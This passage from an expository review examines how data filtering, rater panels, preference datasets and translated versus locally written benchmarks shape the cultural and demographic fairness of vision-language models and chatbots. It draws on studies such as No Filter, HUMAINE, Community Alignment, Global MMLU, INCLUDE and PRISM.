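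Two studies at Google measured what such losses do to a model, which the audit did not. Both used SigLIP, a newer model related to CLIP. In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) trained some models only on pairs with English captions and others on pairs from the whole world, with the captions translated into English. They trained all the models on the same number of pairs. The table gives the models' accuracy.

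| Test | English captions only | Worldwide, translated |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet objects | 70.4% | 68.2% |
| COCO, finding a picture's caption | 59.3% | 54.0% |
| Landmarks from 84 countries | 43.8% | 49.5% |
| Household objects from 63 countries | 48.5% | 50.0% |
| Everyday objects from six world regions | 91.8% | 92.8% |
| Naming the country where a photo was taken | 23.2% | 36.5% |

ImageNet and COCO, the two standard tests, contain mostly Western pictures, so a developer who relied only on them would choose English-only training data. A model trained on that data mistook the Milad Tower in Tehran for the CN Tower in Toronto. It correctly identified household objects in 29.9% of pictures from the poorest homes and 62.4% of pictures from the richest, a gap of 32.5 points. Training on worldwide data narrowed the gap to 27.4 points.

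Pouget and colleagues recommend training on worldwide data first and finishing with a short period on English data. When English data made up the last sixth of training, the model matched the English-only model on ImageNet (70.3%) and beat it on landmarks (45.9%). But it kept only about two of the nearly six points that training on worldwide data had added on landmarks. Mixing one part English data with five parts worldwide data throughout training kept the whole gain on landmarks but lowered ImageNet accuracy by 1.4 points.

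Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, separated the effect of a quality filter from that of language. They compared 5 billion English pairs chosen at random with 5 billion chosen by CLIP and 5 billion chosen by a classifier they had trained on multilingual web data. The results are error rates, so lower is better.

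| Test | Random English pairs | CLIP filter | Multilingual classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 standard tests | 23.2% | 22.1% | 23.4% |
| Average of 6 cultural tests | 49.5% | 55.0% | 61.8% |
| Household objects | 49.4% | 51.4% | 47.1% |
| Landmarks | 44.2% | 46.4% | 70.2% |
| Naming the region where a photo was taken | 55.8% | 63.7% | 71.3% |

The CLIP filter raised scores by about 1 point on the standard tests and lowered them by more than 5 on the cultural ones. Most of that loss comes from the three tests of identifying where a photograph was taken, on which errors rose by 8 to 10 points. Errors rose by only 1 to 2 points on the three tests of recognising things. Only this smaller loss harms someone who wants to know what is in a picture, although a model that can't tell countries apart has presumably learned less about what is particular to each. The multilingual classifier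 did even worse on average, so building a filter from more varied data isn't enough.

The CLIP filter reduced one measure of gender bias. When choosing between "male" and "female" for pictures of all sorts of things, the model trained on random English pairs chose "male" 81% of the time, and the one trained on CLIP's selection did so 64% of the time. A filter can therefore leave fewer women in the data, as in DataComp, without increasing the model's bias towards men.

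### A hundred billion pairs

A developer with enough computing power can keep more of the data. For their main experiments, Wang and colleagues collected 100 billion pairs and removed harmful images and personal information, but did not filter by quality or language. They compared models trained on all the pairs with models trained on a random tenth, for the same total amount of training. In the largest model, average error on the standard tests stayed at 24.5%, while error on the cultural tests fell from 41.8% to 39.5%. The preference for "male" did not improve (85.0% with the smaller dataset, 86.6% with the larger). More data from the same source includes more examples of rare things but also repeats the same associations.

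Even among 100 billion image-text pairs, seven languages, including Hindi, Swahili and Māori, together made up only 0.8% of the data. The team raised each to 1%. Filipino had started at 0.11%, so each of its pairs now counted about nine times as much. The model's failure rate at finding the right picture for a Filipino caption fell from 83.7% to 74.9%, with little change in English. Māori had started at 0.001%, or about a million pairs, so each pair counted about a thousand times as much. Its failure rate fell only from 99.6% to 96.2%.

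## Stratified panels that rate chatbots

A chatbot's answer can suit one person and annoy another, whereas a gender classifier's answer is right or wrong. Testers therefore rank chatbots by asking people which of two answers they prefer, and developers train chatbots on records of such choices, known as preference data. The results depend on who chooses. Chatbot Arena, an influential public ranking, relies on anonymous, self-selected visitors to its website. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, introduced HUMAINE, a ranking whose raters come from predefined demographic groups.

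### How HUMAINE compares chatbots

Petrova and colleagues recruited 23,404 people in the US and the UK through Prolific, a company that runs an online panel. They used 22 strata: three age bands and four ethnic groups in each country, plus three political groups in the US and five in the UK. Unlike ordinary strata, these overlap, since a Hispanic Democrat aged 25 belongs to three of them. Prolific's participants are volunteers, so the method is closer to quota sampling than to random sampling.

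Each participant chose a topic and talked to two anonymous chatbots, sending every message to both at once. After at least three turns, the participant picked a winner or declared a tie on task performance, communication style, adaptability, and trust and safety, and then on the conversation as a whole. Each comparison produced five judgments, so the 119,890 judgments come from about 24,000 comparisons.

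The 28 chatbots form 378 pairs. Each stratum has between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, an average of about five to seven per pair. That is too few to rank the chatbots separately in each stratum, so Petrova and colleagues fitted a single statistical model to all the data.

### Turning choices into rankings

The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, gives every competitor a strength and predicts each contest from the difference between the two strengths. Davidson's extension allows for ties. HUMAINE's version also allows for differences between groups. Each chatbot i has a general skill θ(i) and an adjustment for every age band, ethnic group and political group, which is positive if the group likes the chatbot more than other groups do. For a particular rater, u(i) is the sum of the three adjustments that apply to that person. Chatbot i's advantage over chatbot j is then

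η = θ(i) − θ(j) + (u(i) − u(j)) / √3

Dividing by √3 keeps the three adjustments together on the same scale as a single one. The advantage determines the chance of each outcome:

chance that i wins = e^η / Z

chance of a tie = ν / Z

chance that j wins = e^(−η) / Z

Z is e^η + e^(−η) + ν, so the three probabilities add up to 1, and ν controls how common ties are. Suppose ν is 0.22, so that two equally good chatbots tie about 10% of the time. If i has an advantage of 0.2 with one rater, i wins 54% of the time and j wins 36%. If another rater's age, ethnicity and politics lower the advantage to −0.1, i wins 41% of the time and j wins 50%.

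The model is hierarchical, meaning it also estimates how large the adjustments for age, ethnicity and politics usually are. It uses these estimates to pull each adjustment towards zero, most strongly where there is little data, so a few lucky wins in one stratum don't put a chatbot at the top of that stratum's ranking.

Petrova and colleagues use post-stratification to rank the chatbots for the whole population. They average each chatbot's adjustments, weighted by each group's share of the population, and add the result to the chatbot's skill. The weights come from census data, but neither country's census collects data on political party, so the political weights must have another source. The weighting also does not correct for gender or education, which the strata leave out.

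### What the panel found

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 by this measure. Preferences varied most by age. A chatbot's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it ranked fifth in the US and tenth in the UK.

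Ranks can exaggerate small differences. Many of the lower-ranked chatbots were statistically indistinguishable, so a few votes could move one of them several places. Chance probably doesn't explain the whole age result, because political and ethnic groups of similar size produced only about half as much movement. But Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, which covers data up to June 2026, reports that age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1% of the differences in how individuals judge. A small average difference across thousands of people is enough to reorder chatbots with similar scores. The rankings by age may therefore help a company choosing a chatbot for many older customers, but they don't predict well what any one of those customers will like.

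Older people also found it harder to choose, with overall ties rising from 9.7% of comparisons in the youngest group to 12.5% in the oldest. On trust and safety, 65% of all comparisons ended in a tie, perhaps because ordinary conversations seldom test those qualities.

The ranking covers models from 2025. By June 2026, the leaderboard had 51 models, with three newer Gemini models in the top three places and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a new entry, in fourth. Prolific's *GPT-5.6 joins the HUMAINE leaderboard* reports that the same four still led in July, when there were 54 models. Prolific keeps adding models, and the live leaderboard shows the current ranking.

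The HUMAINE paper's three authors all work for Prolific, which sells access to panels like this one. In a company update, Sinha (2025) wrote that leading AI labs had needed Prolific's participants to evaluate their models. Prolific therefore benefits from a finding that unrepresentative panels mislead developers. But it has published the ratings for others to check, and its later finding that demographics explain very little about individuals is unlikely to help it sell demographic panels.

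### Taste or question mix

Participants chose their own topics, so a difference between age groups could come from their tastes or from the topics they discussed. Suppose a chatbot tends to win conversations about technology and lose those about health, whatever the rater's age. If young people talk more about technology and older people more about health, the chatbot will do better with young people even though both groups have the same tastes. HUMAINE's model has no term for topic, so the gap would appear as an effect of age.

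Nothing in the paper's appendices or limitations section rules this out. Petrova and colleagues had the AI model GPT-4.1 classify the conversations afterwards. It labelled 71.5% of them as information seeking, and the most common subjects were health (12.9%), sports (8.8%) and technology (8.1%). But the paper gives these shares only for all participants together, not by age, and the rankings did not use the classifications. In the limitations section, Petrova and colleagues acknowledge that task complexity "was not controlled" but do not discuss differences in topic between groups.

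One appendix uses the share of ties to test a different assumption, that the effects of age, ethnicity and politics add up. Among Americans, adding the separate effects of age and politics accounted for 93% of the variation between groups in that share. For politics and ethnicity in the UK, it accounted for only about half, though some of those groups were tiny, with 26 observations for Black supporters of Reform UK. A ranking for such a combined group is therefore less reliable than one for a whole age band.

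Prolific later found some evidence that people judge chatbots differently depending on the topic. In conversations about health, law, relationships and religion, for example, people were more likely to prefer one chatbot overall but rate the other higher on trust.

The published data includes information about the tasks, so an analyst could look for the effect by comparing age groups within each topic. The samples would be small, however, because even health, the largest topic, has only about 3,100 comparisons, or eight per pair of chatbots before dividing by age. Another option is to give everyone the same tasks. Petrova and colleagues did this in a pilot study, in which 514 Americans did tasks such as planning meals and a European trip, but they used the pilot to choose the qualities that participants would rate, not to compare age groups.

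Why older people's ratings differ may hardly matter to a 60-year-old choosing a chatbot, who will probably ask the kinds of questions other older people ask. It does matter to a developer who wants to serve older users better. The developer would need to change the chatbot's style if older users have different tastes, or improve its knowledge of certain subjects if they ask different questions.

### Why similar answers hide disagreement

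For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) wrote a fixed set of 60 everyday requests, such as how to overcome stage fright or who the Normans were. With the polling company YouGov, they surveyed 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples of 3,000 each from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 of the requests and picked a favourite from four possible answers to each.

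Most of the requests tested one of two dimensions that the political scientists Inglehart and Welzel found in the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values (religion, family and authority) to secular-rational values, and the other from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression values. Of the four answers, two leaned toward opposite ends of the dimension, one was balanced, and one was the default answer from Llama 3.3, a Meta model. The researchers also had 21 models answer the same requests and used GPT-4o to judge which way the answers leaned.

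People's choices varied widely in every country. In English, nearly all the models' answers leaned towards secular-rational values and self-expression, but only 41% of people's scores did. The models were somewhat less uniform in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some leaned the other way.

The 41% figure is not the share of people whom the models satisfy. Zhang and colleagues left out every choice of the default answer, because it usually leaned the same way as one of the others. But people chose it often, from 35% of the time in India to 61% in the US. Without those choices, a typical participant's score on each dimension came from only about three to five answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, someone who picked at random among the other three answers would typically score about 0.2 from the middle, so part of the spread in people's scores is noise. The models' scores would scatter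 less in any case, because they are averages over many more requests. Still, people's scores centred on the balanced answer, so people often chose traditional answers, which the models rarely wrote.

This matters for preference data because raters can choose only among the answers they are shown. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user struggling with a loss. Some people would like the chatbot to affirm their faith, and others would prefer a secular reply. If all four candidate answers are secular, religious raters must choose on some other basis, such as length. Their choices can then look just like everyone else's, and recruiting more religious raters would not reveal the disagreement.

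Developers usually generate the candidates independently. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, a set of four contained at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time and at least one survival-oriented answer 30% of the time. Raising the 15% to 60% by drawing more answers would take at least 23 independent answers per request instead of four, and more if some requests almost never produce a traditional answer.

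Negatively correlated sampling makes an answer less likely to enter a set that already contains a similar one. Zhang and colleagues did this by asking one model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values". This raised the share of sets containing a traditional answer to 60% and the share containing a survival-oriented answer to 53%.

To test whether such sets improve training, the team took opening messages from PRISM, an earlier preference dataset, and generated candidate answers in three ways. GPT-4o, playing a rater who always favours one value, picked the best answer in each set. The team trained models on those choices, then had GPT-4o compare each trained model's answers with the original model's. The table shows how often a small Llama model's answers fitted the target value better after preference tuning, where 50% means no change.

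| Target value | One model, independent answers | 21 models, independent answers | One model, negatively correlated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

Using answers from 21 models helped much less than asking one model for varied answers, presumably because the 21 tend to lean the same way. But when the researchers gave the small model examples of preferred answers in its prompt instead of training it, it reached 43% on survival values with one model's negatively correlated answers and 49% with answers from 21 models.

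Using the same judge to choose the answers and mark the results is reasonable here, because the experiment tests only whether a model can learn a given rater's preferences. The experiment does not show that real people would prefer the trained models. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only two dimensions of value. A model asked for "diverse values" may supply religious and secular answers well but miss differences that seldom appear in its training data.

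### Who and what is in Community Alignment

Zhang and colleagues then used this technique to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons. A data-labelling company hired the 3,603 raters in the same five countries, separately from the 15,000 people in the survey. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English.

The team wanted the raters to match each country's generative AI users but fell short. People over 55 had trouble with the software and often needed help by video call. All raters needed some English, because the instructions were in English and the researchers wanted to check the raters' written explanations of their choices. In India, 69% of the raters were men and about 82% were graduates. The researchers therefore selected balanced subsets, totaling 2,215 people, that roughly match each country's targets for age, gender and ethnicity.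 They could not balance the subsets by education, and they warn against treating them as fully representative.

The questions in Community Alignment are less varied than its raters. Raters began with preset prompts and later wrote their own. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) used the dataset's 26,521 English conversations, of which 19,981 (75%) started from one of 560 preset prompts. A Llama model drafted the preset prompts under instructions to avoid subjects including physical and mental health, politics and human rights. Raters could therefore ask about health only in a follow-up message or in a conversation they started themselves, although it was the most common subject when HUMAINE's participants chose their own.

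At least ten people answered each of 2,582 preset prompts, so a researcher can see how much they disagree about the same request, which HUMAINE does not allow. But a model trained on those answers learns little about subjects that the prompts leave out.

### PLURAL and the survey's questions

Preference datasets rarely cover many countries, because recruiting raters is slow and expensive. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) instead converts an existing survey into preference data. The Integrated Values Survey holds the answers of 156,658 people in 92 countries, mostly from face-to-face interviews with nationally representative samples. The first release of PLURAL covers 20 of these countries, with 100 respondents from each, drawn in proportion to the country's mix of sex, age and education.

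For each respondent, a language model read the person's demographic details and their answers to a group of related survey questions. It then invented a request that someone might make to a chatbot, a reply that fit the respondent's values and one that did not. This produced about 500,000 examples, some 250 for each of the 2,000 respondents. The model inferred the "preferences" from what respondents had told an interviewer, and none of them saw the requests or the replies.

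The survey's designers decided what to ask. Of its 59 groups of questions, Agarwal and colleagues kept the 41 about what people ought to do and dropped those about personal habits or the state of the world. They had chosen the combined survey over the two longer surveys it draws on because it covers more countries, although it has fewer questions. PLURAL can therefore represent how people in Zimbabwe answer questions about family or work, but it has no data on what they would ask a chatbot. Extending it to all 92 countries would add respondents but no new questions.

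A model can learn something about national values from the data. The researchers trained a small Llama model separately for each of five countries. They then compared each model's answers on 900 dilemmas with that country's profile in GLOBE, a separate survey of middle managers. Training reduced the average error by between 16% (Japan) and 28% (India), but the trained models retained only about 18% of the variation between the countries' GLOBE profiles.

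The researchers asked people which of two answers was more typical of their country's values. People in India and Japan chose the PLURAL model's answer over the original model's about 71% of the time. In Brazil the figure was 58%, which was not a statistically significant preference. People preferred the PLURAL model's answers to those of a model trained on Community Alignment 62% of the time in India and 52% in Brazil. The researchers had picked requests on which the models differed most, so the gap on ordinary requests is probably smaller. They could not run the test in Malaysia or Zimbabwe because Prolific had too few participants there.

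A typical answer is also not necessarily one that people want. For respondents who told the interviewer that men have more right to a job than women, PLURAL includes answers that defend this view. Agarwal and colleagues let developers decide what to do with such examples.

How much countries seem to differ depends on the questions people are asked. A simple classifier correctly identified which of five countries a respondent came from 89% of the time using their survey answers. Zhang and colleagues found that on everyday requests, people's values differed widely within each of five countries but followed much the same pattern in all of them. The two studies cover different countries and measure values differently, so the comparison is loose. But the everyday requests were for things like travel tips and help with writing, while the questions behind Inglehart and Welzel's dimensions are about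 God, abortion and national pride. A chatbot trained mainly on questions like these could learn to vary its treatment of users by country more than their everyday requests call for.

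## Translated tests and locally written questions

Knowledge benchmarks also depend on who chooses the questions. The cheapest way to test a model in many languages is to translate an English exam, often MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to US law. Translation gives every language the same number of questions, as equal allocation would, but the Hindi questions still come from English-language sources, many of them American.

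### American questions in 42 languages

Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024), in *Global MMLU*, measured how much of the exam depends on a particular culture. They drew 50 questions from each subject, 2,850 in all, and had 200 people review them. At least three reviewers judged whether each question required knowledge of a culture, a region or a dialect of English. A question counted as culture-bound if half or more of its reviewers applied the same label, and 792 questions (28%) met that threshold.

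Western culture accounted for 86.5% of the culture labels, South Asian culture for 4% and African culture for 1.1%. North America accounted for 64.5% of the region labels and Europe for 20.4%. About 74% of the questions on Western culture concerned the United States. All the questions on "moral scenarios" counted as culture-bound, because the instructions specify American moral standards.

The 28% figure is based on equal weights for every subject. The full exam has many more questions on law and moral scenarios than on most other subjects, so weighting by subject size would probably raise it.

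Singh and colleagues translated the exam into 41 other languages, using human translators or editors for 25 of them and software alone for the rest. They then ranked 14 models in each language on the whole sample and on each subset. Compared with the whole-sample ranking, an average of 3.4 models changed rank on the neutral questions, moving 3.7 places in total. On the culture-bound questions, an average of 5.7 models changed rank, moving 7.3 places in total, or about half a place per model across all 14.

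Part of this difference comes from the sizes of the two subsets. Neutral questions make up 72% of the sample, so a ranking based on them can hardly differ much from the overall one. The culture-bound subset is smaller, so closely matched models change places by chance more often. Ranking the models on 792 randomly chosen questions would show how much of the movement is due to culture.

The subsets also cover different subjects.

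| Subject area | All 2,850 questions | Culture-bound | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science, technology and mathematics | 33.3% | 2.9% | 45.0% |
| Humanities | 22.8% | 55.8% | 10.1% |
| Social sciences | 21.1% | 26.3% | 19.1% |
| Medicine | 12.3% | 2.4% | 16.1% |
| Business and other | 10.5% | 12.6% | 9.7% |

Large models averaged 66.8% on the culture-bound questions and 61.6% on the neutral ones. Singh and colleagues attribute the gap to subject matter, because models did better in the humanities and social sciences than in science and medicine. A model that ranks higher on the culture-bound subset may therefore just be relatively good at history. In a smaller edition with 200 questions of each kind per language, models did better on the neutral ones. Using equal numbers of questions cannot by itself change which average is higher, so the edition's choice of questions, languages or models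 must explain the reversal.

A high score on the culture-bound questions in Hindi mostly shows that a model can answer questions about the United States in Hindi. Dropping those questions makes the exam fairer but adds nothing about India, and the remaining questions are largely about science and medicine. Singh and colleagues recommend reporting separate scores for the culture-bound questions and the rest.

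The wording of a translation can also distort results. In Yoruba, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better on machine-translated questions than on those translated by people. Singh and colleagues suspect that the models had learned their Yoruba largely from machine-translated text. If so, a machine-translated test overstates how well the models understand what Yoruba speakers write.

### Questions people wanted answered

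An earlier project avoided translation. *TyDi QA* (Clark, Choi and colleagues, 2020) collected 204,000 questions with answers in 11 languages, chosen because they differ widely in grammar. Native speakers read the first 100 characters of a Wikipedia article, then wrote a question they were curious about but could not answer. The question could stray from the article's subject, so someone who had read that an apple is a fruit might ask what disease Steve Jobs died of. The researchers searched for each question on Wikipedia in the same language and took the top article. Annotators then marked the passage that answered the question, if there was one.

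People who see an answer before writing the question tend to reuse its words, which lets a model find the answer by matching words. Translators tend to keep English word order and write more formally than native speakers do. Locally written questions also cover different topics. One Bengali writer asked about the taste of sapodilla, a fruit that English texts seldom mention.

The method also showed where information was missing. Annotators found a passage containing the answer for half of the English questions but only 24% of the Swahili ones. The Swahili Wikipedia articles were on average a sixth as long as the English ones. A translated exam would not show this gap, because its writers chose questions they could already answer.

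TyDi QA's answers are mostly a few words long. Arora, Karpinska and colleagues (2024), in *CaLMQA*, collected questions that need answers of a paragraph or more and that are asked only or mainly by people from the cultures associated with a language. They took 923 from web forums in 11 languages, including Hindi and Hungarian. For 12 languages with little text online, such as Fijian and Kirundi, they paid native speakers to write another 548. The final version of *CaLMQA* (2025) has 51,700 questions, including one in Kirundi about why the first king of Burundi was called Ntare, or "Lion". Under its new definition, a question is culturally specific if it refers to something found in only one or a few cultures, or if its answer depends on the region, as with questions about how to register a birth.

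For comparison, the 2024 version included 51 culture-free questions taken from an English-language Reddit forum and translated into the other languages. Native speakers of five languages rated three models' answers to both kinds of question. An answer to a culture-free question had a 67% chance of getting a higher rating than an answer to a culturally specific one. But each language had only one rater, who judged ten questions of each kind, and the culture-free questions tended to be about science and health. Subject matter may therefore explain part of the gap, as it does in Global-MMLU. The final version also reports more factual errors in answers to culturally specific questions.

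### Local exams and Indian experts

Many countries already have large stocks of local questions in their own exams. For *INCLUDE*, Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) gathered 197,243 multiple-choice questions in 44 languages from 52 countries. The questions come from school and university exams, professional licensing exams and tests for permits such as driving licences. About 40% came from earlier collections, and native speakers checked the rest against the original exam papers. For routine testing, the team drew a subset of 22,635 questions, with at most 550 per language (500 from subjects with regional content and 50 from science and mathematics).

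GPT-4o scored highest, at about 77%, but its results varied widely within a single language. In Greek, it averaged 71% overall but 54% on medical licensing questions. In Persian, it scored 43% on professional certification exams and more than 66% in geography and sociology.

History allows a fairer comparison of local and general knowledge because the subject stays the same. GPT-4o did better on world history than on regional history in every language that had both kinds of exam, except Telugu. This suggests that the model lacked local knowledge, although the regional exams may also have been harder.

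OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes a test that 261 Indian experts wrote from scratch. Its 2,278 questions cover ten subjects, including food, law, religion and sport, in 12 languages. One is Hinglish, the mixture of Hindi and English that many Indians speak. The experts also wrote a marking scheme for each question, with points for what a good answer should include or avoid, and another AI model uses it to grade answers. Each combination of language and subject has only about 19 questions, too few to measure how well a model answers questions about food in Odia, for instance.

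OpenAI tried the experts' questions on its strongest models at the time and kept only those that most of these models failed to answer acceptably. The website Parameter reported that GPT-5 scored below 40% when the test came out. Because of this filtering, the low score doesn't mean that Indian users got bad answers most of the time. The filter leaves room to measure later progress. OpenAI notes that the filter may also disadvantage its own models against competitors' models, which weren't used to select the questions.

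Newer models have since replaced GPT-4o and GPT-5, so these scores don't show what current models know. In November 2025, OpenAI already considered the professionally translated MMLU saturated, with the best models clustered near the maximum score.

### Comparing scores between languages

If a model scores 80% on the French translation of an exam and 60% on the Swahili translation, the gap must come from how well the model handles the two languages or from the quality of the translations. If it gets those scores on two locally written exams, the Swahili exam may be harder. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge that their exams vary in difficulty both between and within languages. Clark and colleagues also warn against comparing scores across languages, as does OpenAI.

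Even the scoring rules can favour some languages. When Romanou and colleagues raised the limit on GPT-4o's answers from 50 to 512 tokens, its average score rose by 3.1 points, but its Uzbek score rose by 17.2. In Uzbek, it had often explained the background first and run out of space before answering.

Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025), in *MultiLoKo*, came closest to linking translated tests with locally written questions. They had native speakers of 31 languages write 500 questions per language, based on popular Wikipedia pages in that language, and left out topics known worldwide. Translators then put the English questions into the other 30 languages and the questions from those languages into English.

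For some languages, a model's scores on local and translated questions differed by more than 20 points. Yet the 11 models ranked in the same order by average score on both. A translated test may therefore be good enough for choosing a model for general use, but it is a poor guide to which languages the model handles badly. It may also be a poor guide to the best model for a single language, since differences between languages can cancel out in an average.

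Asking the local questions in English gave a rough check on their difficulty. The Bengali questions ranked 26th from the easiest among the languages when asked in Bengali but fourth when asked in English, so the models' main problem was probably their Bengali. Tagalog had the second-highest score, and Hupkes and Bogoychev suspect its writers asked easier questions. The check is imperfect because a model may know a fact in one language and not in another. Of the questions the best models got right in English or the local language, they got fewer than half right in both.

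Exam boards have a more general technique, which is to put the same few "anchor" questions into two different tests. Item response theory, a statistical theory of testing, then separates the ability θ of whoever takes the test from the difficulty b of a question. In its simplest form,

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(b − θ))

Suppose a model gets 80% of the anchor questions right in one language and 60% in another. Solving the formula for θ − b in each language gives the model an ability 0.98 units lower in the second. On local questions, it gets 70% in the first language and 60% in the second. If the two local tests were equally hard, the second score would be 47%, so the second language's local questions must be easier.

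This calculation requires anchors that are equally hard in both languages after translation. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) examines whether the theory carries over between languages when language models take the tests. The calculation also assumes that the anchors and the local questions test the same ability. Suppose a model is good at science in the second language but knows little about the place where people speak it. The anchors would be science questions or something equally neutral, so the formula would attribute the model's wrong answers about local matters to the difficulty of the questions. Adjusting for difficulty would then hide the weakness that the local questions had exposed.

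*Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday common sense, has the questions needed for anchoring but does not use them for that purpose. It offers 100 locally written questions in each of 136 language varieties, and 103 culturally neutral questions translated into 131. Guessing gives 50% on the local questions, which have two possible answers, and 25% on the translated ones, which have four, so the raw scores are not comparable. Some models average above 90%, but on the translated questions the best commercial model scored 68 points lower in its worst language than in its best.

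Local people's scores on the same questions would show whether a model scores poorly because the questions are hard or because it lacks the knowledge to answer them. TyDi QA estimates such scores for finding the right passage. An early multilingual model scored almost the same in Bengali (60.3 out of 100) and Finnish (60.8), but people scored 85.5 in Bengali and 76.3 in Finnish. The model was 25 points behind people in Bengali and 16 behind in Finnish. The human scores are approximate, because each comes from comparing one annotator with two others, and the annotators differed between languages. For INCLUDE, the marks of the candidates who sat the original exams could provide the same comparison.

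### Exam writers, experts and users

Locally written questions are not always typical of what local people ask. Clark and colleagues distinguish people who want to know something from examiners, who know the answer and want to test whether someone else does. INCLUDE's questions are the kind examiners ask. Students revising for an exam may well ask a chatbot such questions, but few other people would.

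Experts are also unusual users. IndQA's experts include a screenwriter and actor who has worked on over 750 Telugu films, a chess grandmaster and a professor who studies the temples of Odisha. OpenAI asked them for difficult questions that require reasoning, but much of what people ask a chatbot is easy. Most of Global PIQA's authors are researchers in language technology, although one group spent a month adapting sentences they had heard from family and friends.

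TyDi QA's question writers were closer to ordinary users because they wanted to know the answers. But they got their ideas from Wikipedia articles, and the guidelines discouraged requests for opinions. Many of the CaLMQA questions are the most natural because they came from people seeking help on a forum. However, the researchers kept only the culturally specific ones, so a Hungarian's question about a Hungarian tax form would have qualified, but not one about a headache or a spreadsheet.

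Comparing benchmark scores with users' preferences is one way to test whether local questions are more relevant. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025) did this for Chinese with ratings from Chatbot Arena. Scores on CMMLU, a Chinese exam benchmark, had a correlation of 0.68 with the ratings, compared with 0.47 and 0.49 for two translations of MMLU. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) objects that the analysis did not control for the models' general strength, which may account for part of the difference.

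*Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) found a slight to moderate negative correlation between INCLUDE scores and ratings from the same site, now called LMArena. INCLUDE contains questions from CMMLU, so local exam questions evidently don't always predict users' preferences. The choice of models and languages may explain the conflict. The ratings are also an imperfect standard, since the site's visitors are self-selected and may reward a pleasant style as well as knowledge.

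None of these tests measures how often a group asks each kind of question. INCLUDE has up to 500 questions per language from regional subjects and 50 from science and mathematics, regardless of how often speakers of that language would ask about each. If a model is weaker on local questions, a purely local test understates how well it serves people who seldom ask them. To weight the results correctly, a tester would need records of what each group asks.

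## The PRISM study of who asks chatbots what

Records of what each group asks are rare, because most public collections of chatbot conversations include little information about the users. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) introduces PRISM, a dataset that links chatbot conversations to a survey of the 1,500 participants, who were born in 75 countries and chose their own questions. The team could therefore examine whether different groups ask different things and whether they prefer different chatbots.

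### How the team collected the conversations

Kirk and colleagues recruited paid participants in November and December 2023 through Prolific, the company behind HUMAINE. For the UK and the US, Prolific supplied samples matched to census data on age, gender and ethnicity. For the rest of the world, the team ran 31 smaller studies, nearly all limited to one country each, with quotas meant to give each region a similar number of participants.

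The study could fill its quotas only from Prolific's panel. All 6,584 eligible panel members in Africa lived in South Africa, and 94% of the Middle Eastern participants came from Israel. Nine participants were born in India and four in China, while 42% were born in the UK or the US. The US sample had too many white and middle-aged people. Even after the team dropped some participants to bring the UK and US samples closer to the census, some groups' shares still differed from it by about 7 percentage points.

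The team asked each participant to have six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to them or reflecting their values, and two about something controversial in their community or country. Kirk and colleagues report that about 61% of the 8,011 conversations began with an instruction to discuss values or controversies.

Up to four of 21 chatbots replied to each opening message. The participant rated every reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100, and then continued the conversation with the highest-rated chatbot.

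### Measuring who asks about what

To find topics, the team used a language model to turn each opening message into a list of numbers, so that messages with similar meanings got similar lists. An algorithm then searched for dense clusters of at least 80 messages. It found 22, on topics including job searches, religion, recipes and climate change. About 70% of the messages fell into one of these clusters, and the rest fitted none.

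Kirk and colleagues then calculated an over-representation factor for each group g and topic t:

factor(g,t) = (group g's share of the messages on topic t) / (group g's share of all participants)

A factor of 1 means a group raised the topic as often as its size would predict. Women wrote 168 of the 286 messages about gender and LGBTQ+ identity, or 59%. They made up 48% of the participants, so their factor is 1.23. Non-binary people have a factor of 3.5, but that figure is based on only 14 messages.

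If every group writes the same number of messages per person, multiplying a group's factor for a topic by the topic's share of all messages gives the topic's share of that group's messages. Gender and LGBTQ+ identity accounted for 3.6% of all messages, so by this calculation the topic made up about 4.4% of women's messages and 2.6% of men's.

A factor cannot show which characteristic accounts for a difference, since older participants might also be more religious, for example. The team therefore fitted a regression for each topic. Each regression estimates how much being in a group rather than a reference group, such as men or Americans, changes the chance that a message is on the topic when the person's other characteristics and the type of conversation stay the same.

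Some groups did raise different topics. Women and non-binary people asked about gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did. People aged 55 and over asked more about elections and travel than those aged 18 to 24, and less about relationships and finding a job. Black participants asked less about climate change than white participants did. Americans asked more about abortion than people from almost every other region did. Middle Eastern participants asked more about the Israel–Palestine conflict, but nearly all of them were Israelis writing within weeks of the 7 October 2023 attack.

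Of the 638 coefficients for demographic groups, 73 (11%) were statistically significant at the 1% level. Chance alone would produce about six, so the groups do differ. The other 89% are only limited evidence of similarity, because many groups were too small for the regressions to detect a moderate difference. The instructions had a much more consistent effect, with 37 of the 44 coefficients for conversation type significant.

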